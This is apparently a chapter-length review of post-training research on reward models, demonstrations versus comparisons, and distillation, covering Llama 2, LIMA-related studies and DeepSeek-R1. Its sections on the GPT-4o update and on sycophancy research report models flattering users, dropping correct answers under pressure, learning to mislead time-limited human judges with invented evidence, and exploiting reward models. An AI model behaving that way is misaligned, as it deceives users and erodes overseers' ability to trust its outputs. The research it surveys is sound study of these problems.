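In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) also found that a small number of good demonstrations beat a large public collection for training chat models. When they replaced millions of public examples with several thousand from paid annotators, the results improved notably. They later compared 180 of the annotators' answers with the SFT model's and found the model's were often as good. They concluded that annotators should spend more of their effort comparing model outputs.

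For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two answers from different versions of the model, and marked how much better the chosen answer was. The team collected these in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and changed the usual loss to make use of the annotators' degrees of preference:

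reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b) − m).

Here a is the preferred answer, and the margin m is larger when the annotator found that answer clearly better. In one version, m was 1 for "significantly better" and 0 for a near tie, so a clear preference required a wider gap between the scores to reach the same loss. With this version, accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons rose only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0%.

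The team used the reward models to train five successive versions of the chat model. In each round of filtered fine-tuning, the latest 70B chat model generated several answers to each prompt, and the team ran SFT on the best one, much as in AlpacaFarm's expert iteration. Between rounds, annotators compared answers from the latest models, and the team retrained the reward models.

The team used only filtering until the fourth version, when it added PPO, starting from the model that filtering had produced. The smaller chat models learned from the 70B model's selected answers instead of their own, so they were copying demonstrations from a stronger model.

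For the first few versions, the team trained each model only on samples from the one before. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. The team then included the best samples from all previous versions. It reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures.

### How much each round gained

Touvron and colleagues plot each version's win rate against ChatGPT but give few numbers in the text. As scored by Meta's own reward models, the chat model overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third round. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version's win rate was lower than with the reward models, but still above 60%.

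Human raters saw a smaller advantage. On about 4,000 prompts, they preferred the 70B model's answer 36% of the time, called a tie 31.5% of the time, and preferred ChatGPT's answer the remaining 32.5%. Excluding ties, Llama 2 won 53% of the time. The human and automatic tests used different prompts, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, a model trained against a reward model should be expected to score best when that reward model does the scoring.

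The progress from round to round also can't be credited to comparisons alone, because the team changed its sampling method, introduced PPO and, after the third version, added training to help the model remember instructions during long conversations. It did not test whether spending the same money on better demonstrations would have produced similar gains.

### The case for judging over writing

At first, many of the Llama 2 researchers preferred demonstrations, because each one contains more information than a comparison. They changed their minds for three reasons. Like Stiennon and colleagues, they objected that SFT copies weak demonstrations along with good ones. SFT is also limited by how well the most skilled annotators can write. Finally, people can recognise a better answer than they could write themselves, just as someone who cannot paint can still appreciate a painting.

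Their evidence is a plot of reward-model scores in which the lowest-scoring answers gradually disappear over successive versions. The argument predicts this, but training against a reward model should have the same effect even when its scores are mistaken.

The annotators' judgements were not very consistent either. In the final human tests, their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, and it was lowest when the two models were about equally good. The share of near ties also grew as the chat models improved, so comparisons became harder.

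The check of 180 answers is better evidence for stopping at 27,540 demonstrations. If the model already writes about as well as its annotators, it can learn little from more of their answers. But Touvron and colleagues also found that data from different annotation companies led to markedly different models. Demonstrations from better writers might therefore have improved the model further, as LIMA's small set of selected answers suggests.

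### Comparing the two papers

The two papers largely agree that adding demonstrations eventually helps little. LIMA stopped improving with more examples of the same kind, and the Llama 2 team stopped buying demonstrations. The papers disagree about how much a model can still gain after that point. Zhou and colleagues conclude that alignment can be a simple process, whereas Touvron and colleagues consider human feedback essential to the quality of their model.

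The tests of LIMA and Llama 2 can't settle how far demonstrations alone can go, because they measured different things. People found LIMA's answer at least as good as text-davinci-003's on 65% of prompts, and Llama 2's at least as good as ChatGPT's on 67.5%. These figures are close, but the opponents differed, and Llama 2 was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for LIMA. LIMA's main test also used only single prompts, while more than half of Llama 2's prompts against ChatGPT came from conversations with several turns, where LIMA was weak without extra training examples.

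Llama 2's human test was more precise than LIMA's, with a 95% margin of error of 1 to 2 percentage points, but it included no coding or reasoning prompts. Neither test was designed to measure whether answers were correct. A direct comparison would train one pretrained model on LIMA's 1,000 examples, then measure the effect of further training on Llama 2's preference data.

### When raters reward a borrowed style

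Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found a large gap between how much people liked a model's answers and how capable the model was. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers, gathered mostly from conversations users had posted online. Crowdworkers compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better.

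On standard tests of general knowledge, factual question answering and coding, however, the models did no better than the pretrained models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers did not help, but starting from a larger pretrained model did.

The models had mainly learned to imitate ChatGPT's writing style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the model trained on the most data and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers and 98% of the trained model's to have an authoritative tone. In one example, the trained model's explanation of a machine learning algorithm was well organised but completely wrong.

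Training on a narrow task worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate about 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, then compared training on these with training on the general conversations.

| Training data | Natural Questions score, 7B | Natural Questions score, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained LLaMA) | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
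| ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. As with SQuAD, some of these changes may reflect format more than knowledge, because the test requires short, exact answers like those in the narrow training data. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the drop after general training came from a conflict between conversational data and the tests.

These results weaken the evidence from LIMA's preference tests, since style could partly explain why 65% of its answers were rated "equal or better". They do not show that LIMA's answers were inaccurate, because LIMA started from a much larger pretrained model than Gudibande and colleagues' models and learned mostly from answers written by people. The results also do not favour comparisons over demonstrations, because raters who miss errors in confident answers would pass on their preference for those answers to a reward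 model. Gudibande and colleagues did not test RLHF and note that it might have improved their models.

They also warn that copying a more capable model may teach a weaker one to guess. If a demonstration from ChatGPT contains a fact the weaker model has not learned, it trains the weaker model to state something it has no basis for.

### A stronger teacher in place of feedback

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested whether a strong model such as GPT-4 is more useful for comparing answers or for writing them. Early studies of human feedback had not included the equivalent experiment with people.

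Many developers at the time ran SFT on answers from GPT-3.5 and then used GPT-4's comparisons for further training. The "teacher" that wrote the demonstrations was therefore weaker than the "critic" that judged the answers. Sharma and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and trained several pretrained models in three ways:

- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts
- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on GPT-4's comparisons for the other 90%
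- SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts

GPT-4 then judged each model's answers against text-davinci-003's on 805 instructions. Adding GPT-4's comparisons to SFT on GPT-3.5's answers raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points for some models, though LLaMA-7B gained much less. But SFT on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better for every pretrained model, and adding comparisons to it helped little or not at all. Results were similar when Claude wrote the demonstrations, made the comparisons and judged the answers.

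This is surprising because the same model, given the same instructions, produced both the comparisons and the final judgements, which should have favoured DPO. However, no people judged the results, and GPT-4 may favour answers that resemble its own, which would help the models trained to copy it.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that training on feedback works less well than copying a "teacher" when the model being trained, the "student", rarely writes anything as good as the teacher's answers. They illustrate this with 100 possible answers ranked by quality, where the teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Copying the teacher takes the student to about the 80th percentile, while training on feedback can only reinforce the best of what the student already writes.

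Suppose the quality of the student's answers is normally distributed with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and each step up in quality adds 0.025 to the reward. The RLHF target is then also a normal distribution, with its mean raised by 0.025 × 10²/β. With β = 0.1, as in their example, the mean rises by 25 to 65, still well short of the teacher.

In theory, halving β would raise the mean to 90. But an answer that good is five standard deviations above the student's average, so even a million samples would probably not include one. The reward model would have to score such answers without having been trained on any. Such answers, like answer D in the earlier example, are much easier to teach by demonstration.

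Training on feedback can still work better than training on demonstrations if the student sometimes writes better answers than the teacher typically does. The pretrained model also matters, and in experiments by Sharma and colleagues it mattered far more than whose answers the critic had compared. Mistral 7B's win rate was 68.5% when trained on comparisons of LLaMA-7B's answers and 71.1% when trained on comparisons of its own answers. LLaMA-7B's win rate was 47.6% with comparisons of Mistral's answers and 45.0% with comparisons of its own.

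Sharma and colleagues caution against applying their conclusion to human feedback. People usually find it easier to compare answers than to write them, but a language model can need more compute for a comparison than for a demonstration, because it has to process two complete answers.

Their result still strengthens the earlier doubt about the 2020 Reddit experiments, because the benefit of feedback depends partly on how good the demonstrations were.

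### Testing whether fine-tuning teaches only style

Several later studies tested the superficial alignment hypothesis on tasks with measurable answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned models from three families on increasing numbers of examples. Performance on mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions kept improving as a power law, in which each doubling of the data changes performance by the same factor. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

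This need not contradict LIMA's finding that more data made no difference. According to *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), Raghavendra and colleagues found that style stopped improving after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning continued to improve. The helpfulness grades that ChatGPT gave in the LIMA experiments may have mainly measured style.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) added only the superficial part of an aligned model's training to a pretrained model. The resulting model was safer and less toxic, but still did worse than the fully trained model on school-level maths and TruthfulQA. The hypothesis therefore seems to describe style and refusals better than reasoning or accuracy. In support of the hypothesis, *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews evidence that SFT mostly changes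 stylistic tokens, and that forcing new knowledge into a model during SFT makes it fabricate more.

Part of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of words such as "knowledge" and "style". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a measurable quantity:

C(T, δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it can use a model with weights θ.

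The program might contain a compressed set of training examples, a small change to the model's weights or a prompt. If a task needs a very long program to solve from scratch but only a short one with a pretrained model, the pretrained model contains most of the necessary information. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that this is true of many difficult tasks of practical interest.

No method can calculate the length of the shortest program exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. LIMA gives one such limit. LLaMA chooses from about 32,000 tokens, so each takes about 15 bits, and LIMA's 750,000 tokens fit into about 1.4 megabytes even without compression. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found much shorter programs for some of their tasks in mathematics, translation and instruction following. A 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance on some of these tasks.

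However, getting the best performance from a pretrained model usually took a program of megabytes or gigabytes. Models that had also gone through post-training, the stages after pretraining, reached the same performance with programs several orders of magnitude shorter. Post-training had therefore made it far easier to reach performance that pretraining had made possible. This is consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' steady gains, because a task can depend mainly on pretrained knowledge and still take many examples to learn well.

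The measure counts only the length of the finished program, not the data or computation used to find it. A developer may need a million comparisons to find a change to the weights that fits into a few kilobytes. Even if the hypothesis is true in this form, it doesn't follow that 1,000 demonstrations are enough to find the right change, or that finding it takes less data or computation with demonstrations than with comparisons.

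## When raters reward the wrong thing: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training on ratings teaches a model to produce whatever raters approve of. Gudibande and colleagues' crowdworkers approved of confident answers that were wrong, and the labellers in OpenAI's first summarisation experiment rewarded summaries that copied from the source text. People also tend to like answers that agree with them. A model that tells users what they want to hear is called sycophantic. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days.

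### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

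For such updates, OpenAI trains the model with supervised fine-tuning on answers from people or existing models, then with reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to how ChatGPT uses its memory of a user, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

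OpenAI cautiously gave the votes part of the blame. Its "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part", though each had looked beneficial alone. It believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The votes had "likely" amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Earlier that week, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said more simply that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published no experiment that removed the votes and kept the other changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the votes contributed.

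Under the formula for the ideal RLHF model, changes that are harmless alone could do damage together. Suppose the combined reward for a flattering answer is 1 point below that for a candid one, and each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.4 points. After two changes the flattering answer is still 0.2 points behind, but after all three it is 0.2 points ahead. At β = 0.05, the reward multiplies the odds of flattery over candour by about 0.02 with two changes and by about 55 with all three.

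Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, went further than the company and called it "risky" to include thumbs-up data at all.

### What the tests missed

The updated model did well on most of OpenAI's offline tests, and the small number of users who were given it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

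The A/B tests were a weak check on this fault. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences, and usage, so OpenAI was partly testing the model on the same kind of approval it had rewarded in training.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to take hands-on testing more seriously, and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and refine its training to steer models away from sycophancy. Neither post includes measurements of how well these remedies work.

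### Sycophancy in assistants and in preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (a different Sharma from the one who studied AI feedback) had found the same tendency in deployed assistants two years earlier. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2's 70B chat model and two versions of Claude. All five gave more positive feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, even though the user added "but I'm really not sure". When users challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

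To test whether human preferences encouraged this, the team took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these labels predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time on held-out pairs, about as well as a 52B reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

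Reinforcement learning can greatly amplify a small bias like this, as the earlier calculations with β = 0.05 showed. If raters prefer agreeable answers 56% of the time, then under the ideal formula, training would raise the rate at which a model agrees with a false belief from 2% to 72%. In practice, training stops earlier and the reward for truthfulness counteracts the bias.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training makes a model agree with a false belief more often if and only if the average of exp(r/β) is higher among its agreeing answers than among its correcting ones. To measure how often rewards favor agreement, they instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of prompts, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n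 sampling made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write persuasive answers that endorsed them. The reward model scored these sycophantic answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers did not necessarily hold the misconceptions, so a desire for agreement can't fully explain their mistakes. Some probably couldn't tell which answer was true.

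### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of training that exploits this weakness. They trained one 7B model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, first with SFT on demonstrations and then with PPO. The question-answering model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained one version of it with a reward model built from human judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model built from public votes on chatbots. The programming model earned a reward when its program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

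The team paid 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, with bonuses for correct verdicts. Judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| Measure | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after PPO (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after PPO | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
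| Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after PPO | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, judges did worse than random guessing between the two answers. The last row covers only questions that both models got wrong, so PPO had made the errors more convincing. Before PPO, a model's argument sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which revealed the mistake. After PPO, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. The faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the judges wrote.

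In a control experiment, the team rewarded actual correctness instead. The model then gave more correct answers, and its wrong ones misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward rather than from PPO itself. But all the judges worked under time limits, and they might have made fewer errors with more time or expertise. The programming reward was also a stand-in for human ratings.

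### Whether demonstrations avoid the problem

SFT teaches a model to copy the demonstration writers' mistakes and habits, even though it doesn't optimise for approval. If those writers are models that learned from ratings, the new model can copy their sycophancy too, much as FeedME may have passed on the effects of earlier RLHF. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, and two studies from 2026 measured sycophancy after each stage of training.

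Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. They separated the influence of a user's suggestion from how firmly the model held its own answer:

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it.

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and the suggested one 0.3, its lead is 0.69, and a push of 1 overturns it. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.02, the lead is 3.86, and the same push doesn't change the answer. Training after pretraining generally increased these leads, so a finished model can look less sycophantic than its pretrained version even when the push from a suggestion is just as large.

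Yao and colleagues found that even pretrained models shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when a professor had suggested it. But the pretrained models mostly kept their answers when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", whereas every later version, starting with SFT, changed its answers more often. In the Tülu 3 models, the SFT version changed its answers most often and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at SFT, DPO and the final stage. The study can't show which part of the training data was responsible. One possible cause is that demonstrations of polite conversation mostly show an assistant accepting justified corrections.

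*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that preference training increased a model's tendency to abandon correct answers more than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did. The team challenged correct answers to 1,000 questions in 11 ways. OLMo 3's 7B model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after direct preference optimization (DPO). When the team instead ran SFT on the preferred answers from the comparisons used for DPO, the rate rose by less than half as much.

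No human rater had rewarded flattery here. In half of the comparisons, a large model wrote all the preferred answers and a small model wrote all the rejected ones, and the large model gave way to users 22.5 times as often. DPO reinforces whatever the preferred writer does more often than the rejected one, even if few examples show it directly. Only 4% of the data had more than one turn, and a search found 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact, none of them sycophantic. Training on only the large and small models' answers produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels cut it to 0.6%.

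The official Tülu 3 model became slightly less sycophantic after DPO in this study as well, but its rate of sycophancy more than doubled when Blank and colleagues retrained it on answers from the same large and small models. Demonstrations therefore don't prevent sycophancy, and preference training can raise or lower it depending on the comparisons.

These studies measure changed answers to factual questions, which are quite different from the emotional validation OpenAI described. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, also object that researchers have not tested whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

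### Attempts to correct the reward

The simplest remedy is to ask raters to put truth first. The closest test used a reward model instead of people. Sharma and colleagues had Claude 2's reward model score conversations that each began with an added user request for truthful answers. Best-of-n sampling with these scores chose less sycophantic answers, but the improvement on the misconceptions was modest. Instructions also can't help a rater who doesn't know the right answer.

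Changing who does the rating might help more. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because a user who holds a false belief will tend to reward answers that agree with it. ChatGPT's votes come from the users who wrote the prompts, and Llama 2's annotators also judged answers to their own prompts.

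Another approach is to help raters find errors, for example by having a model criticise an answer, write tests for a program or argue the opposing side. Wen and colleagues recommend this but did not try it. They note that most studies of these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

Developers can also subtract a penalty for sycophancy from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, but did not train a model with it. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a small classifier to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity and subtracted its score from the reward. They then used best-of-n, with up to 32 samples, to choose feedback on 300 poems. Drawing more samples made the feedback depend more on whether the user liked the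 poem under the ordinary reward, but less when the penalty was included. They did not measure whether the feedback became less useful, or use reinforcement learning, which might lead a model to produce sycophantic answers that the classifier misses.

Demonstrations have had limited success in reducing sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman describe an earlier study by Wei and colleagues, who fine-tuned four models on survey questions paired with correct answers that ignored the user's opinion. Sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on questions of the same kind, but not on questions about politics or philosophy.

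Rewarding true correctness worked well for Wen and colleagues, but it requires questions whose answers someone can check. OpenAI noted after the rollback that many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where questions often have no such answer.

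## DeepSeek-R1 and training with few demonstrations (2025)

In mathematics and programming, a problem often has a known solution or a set of tests, so a program can check a model's answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained two models mainly on such problems and described them in a January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *Nature* published a version that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Guo, Yang and colleagues report that one model, R1-Zero, learned to solve hard problems with no demonstrations after pretraining. The other, R1, went through SFT twice, mostly on answers written by models.

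### Rewards that a program can check

A checkable reward records whether an answer passes a test the developer set beforehand, while a human rating records someone's opinion of it. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* contrasts the subjectivity of reading preferences with DeepSeek's rule for mathematics and code, which gave 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, and a program compared it with the reference answer. In programming, the checker ran the model's code on test cases.

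Such a checker evaluates only the result, so a confident tone can't raise the reward, but a correct answer gets the same reward whether the reasoning behind it was sound or lucky. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options, so a random guess had a 12.5% to 25% chance of being right. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check.

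People still had to write the problems, reference answers and many of the tests, but nobody had to judge each new sample. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million sampled answers. Even at one minute each, judging them would have taken labellers about 89,000 hours.

### R1-Zero

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues skipped SFT because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They used a short prompt to have the model write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted scores, one for accuracy and one for using the tags. The team used no reward model for reasoning because they had seen models exploit the flaws of learned reward models in long training runs.

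The algorithm was GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question, here 16, and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Based on accuracy alone, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about accuracy from that question. If the model solves a question 15.6% of the time, 93% of groups contain at least one correct answer, but if it solves the question once in a thousand attempts, under 2% do. This may be why the team's early runs on a 7B model and a 16B model brought no meaningful improvement on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a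 contest for strong school students.

On the 2024 AIME, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's reasoning also grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" became common only after about step 8,000, around the time the team doubled the maximum answer length, so the new limit may have contributed.

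The training did little to keep the model near its starting point. The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, and the team replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. Letting the model drift so far would be risky with a reward model, whose scores become unreliable on unfamiliar text, but checking against the right answer works equally well on any text.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. On IF-Eval, a test of following exact instructions, R1-Zero scored 46.6%, below the 58.6% of the pretrained model it started from. It also did poorly at writing and open-ended questions, which its rewards had not covered.

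"No demonstrations" also needs qualifying, because the pretraining data contained a great deal of worked mathematics and code, along with web pages of answers from OpenAI's models. As a check, the team applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's o1, the first model trained for long reasoning. It scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME after RL, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. RL can therefore improve a model that was not trained on o1-style reasoning, though this model's training data presumably included many ordinary worked solutions.

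### The four stages of R1

R1 was DeepSeek's attempt to keep R1-Zero's reasoning and remove its faults. Training had four stages:

1. SFT on a starting set of thousands of demonstrations. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each problem, the team kept the correct and readable ones, and DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, tidied them. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model imitated their examples, and people checked its output.
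2. RL with checkable rewards, plus a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples, mostly correct answers from the model that the second stage had produced. This stage began again from DeepSeek-V3-Base.
4. RL for another 1,700 steps. Reasoning problems kept their checkable rewards, and in the last 400 steps reward models scored answers to general requests for helpfulness and safety.

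| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IF-Eval (instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 63.5 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 64.6 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

After stage 1, the model was DeepSeek-V3-Base with SFT on a few thousand examples. Those examples raised its AIME score from 15.6% by about 70% as much as R1-Zero had gained from millions of samples. This was possible because R1-Zero had already found the solutions. Guo and colleagues describe the stage 1 score as a partial loss compared with R1-Zero and blame the small size of the starting set.

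The demonstrations also set R1's style. Its reasoning often uses "I", whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek chose this style because users found it more engaging, but warns that it may lead to unwarranted trust.

The reward model for helpfulness was trained on 66,000 comparisons made by DeepSeek-V3, not by people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, and the team discarded near ties and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length. General scores rose sharply in the fourth stage, including a 17-point gain on Arena-Hard, but DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs using that benchmark's prompt format. A model also judged the answers on AlpacaEval. The gains may therefore overstate how much people would prefer R1's answers. The team limited training with the helpfulness reward to 400 steps because longer training led to over-optimisation.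 In one run, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

### Filtered fine-tuning with a different rater

R1's third stage follows the same steps as FeedME, the earlier form of filtering that OpenAI used.

| Step | FeedME | R1's third stage |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the samples | A mix of earlier models | The model from stage 2 |
| Judging them | Labellers, on a scale from 1 to 7 | A program, or DeepSeek-V3 with the reference answer in front of it |
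| Keeping some | Answers rated 7 | Correct answers, except those whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks |
| Adding other data | Demonstrations that people wrote | About 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks |
| Training | SFT on the combined set | SFT on the combined set |

In the filtering formula, a checker sets q(y) to 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so the target for SFT is the stage-2 model's own distribution of answers with the wrong ones removed. Suppose the model solves a problem by a clear method in 10% of its attempts and by a clumsy one in 30%, and fails in the rest. After filtering, the clear method makes up 25% of the training answers and the clumsy one 75%. Further rounds would not change these shares, because both methods always pass. Unlike a human rater, the checker can't score the clear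 method higher, so DeepSeek needed separate rules for readability.

Like FeedME's filter, this one favours easy problems, unless the team limited the number of answers that it kept for each.

SFT passed on the full benefit of the earlier RL. The new model slightly outscored the stage-2 model on AIME and LiveCodeBench without any RL of its own. In AlpacaFarm, by contrast, a model trained on selected answers gained only a small part of those answers' improvement in quality. R1's dataset was far larger, with about 600,000 reasoning answers and about 4.3 billion tokens in total, more than 5,000 times as much text as LIMA's.

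### Teaching smaller models

DeepSeek also used SFT to train smaller models from other developers on the same 800,000 examples, a process known as distillation. To test whether a small model could do as well with RL alone, the team trained Qwen2.5-32B separately with each method. The RL run lasted more than 10,000 steps.

| Training of the 32B model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench |
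|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL with checkable rewards | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| SFT on R1's dataset | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

SFT on filtered answers beat RL on every test. This seems to reverse the InstructGPT result, in which RL beat SFT, but the two studies used very different demonstrations. InstructGPT's SFT model was trained on short answers written by contractors, while the 32B model was trained on long, checked solutions from a model about 20 times its size. The result agrees with the experiments in which SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat training on GPT-4's comparisons.

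The comparison leaves out the compute used to produce the teacher. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, compared with 5,000 for creating the SFT data. Copying an ability through demonstrations took little compute, but RL on a larger model had first developed that ability. The team expects that going further will require stronger pretrained models and more RL. The distilled models in these tests received only SFT, although the team thought adding RL could help substantially.

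The experiment provides less evidence about demonstrations written by people. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* includes the claim that distilled models consistently beat models trained on human-written data, but its main comparisons are with RL and with other companies' models. A direct test would train the 32B model on human solutions to the same problems. According to the paper, such solutions would probably teach less because people often leave out the steps in which they check and correct their work.

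### Several teachers and one student

Developers in 2026 have also used distillation to merge several specialised models into one. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, explain that when developers mix mathematics, programming and other tasks in a single RL run, gains in one area eventually reduce performance in another. Separate teams can instead train a specialist model for each area. DeepSeek combined six specialists into its December 2025 model, V3.2, through SFT on their answers, followed by one mixed stage of RL.

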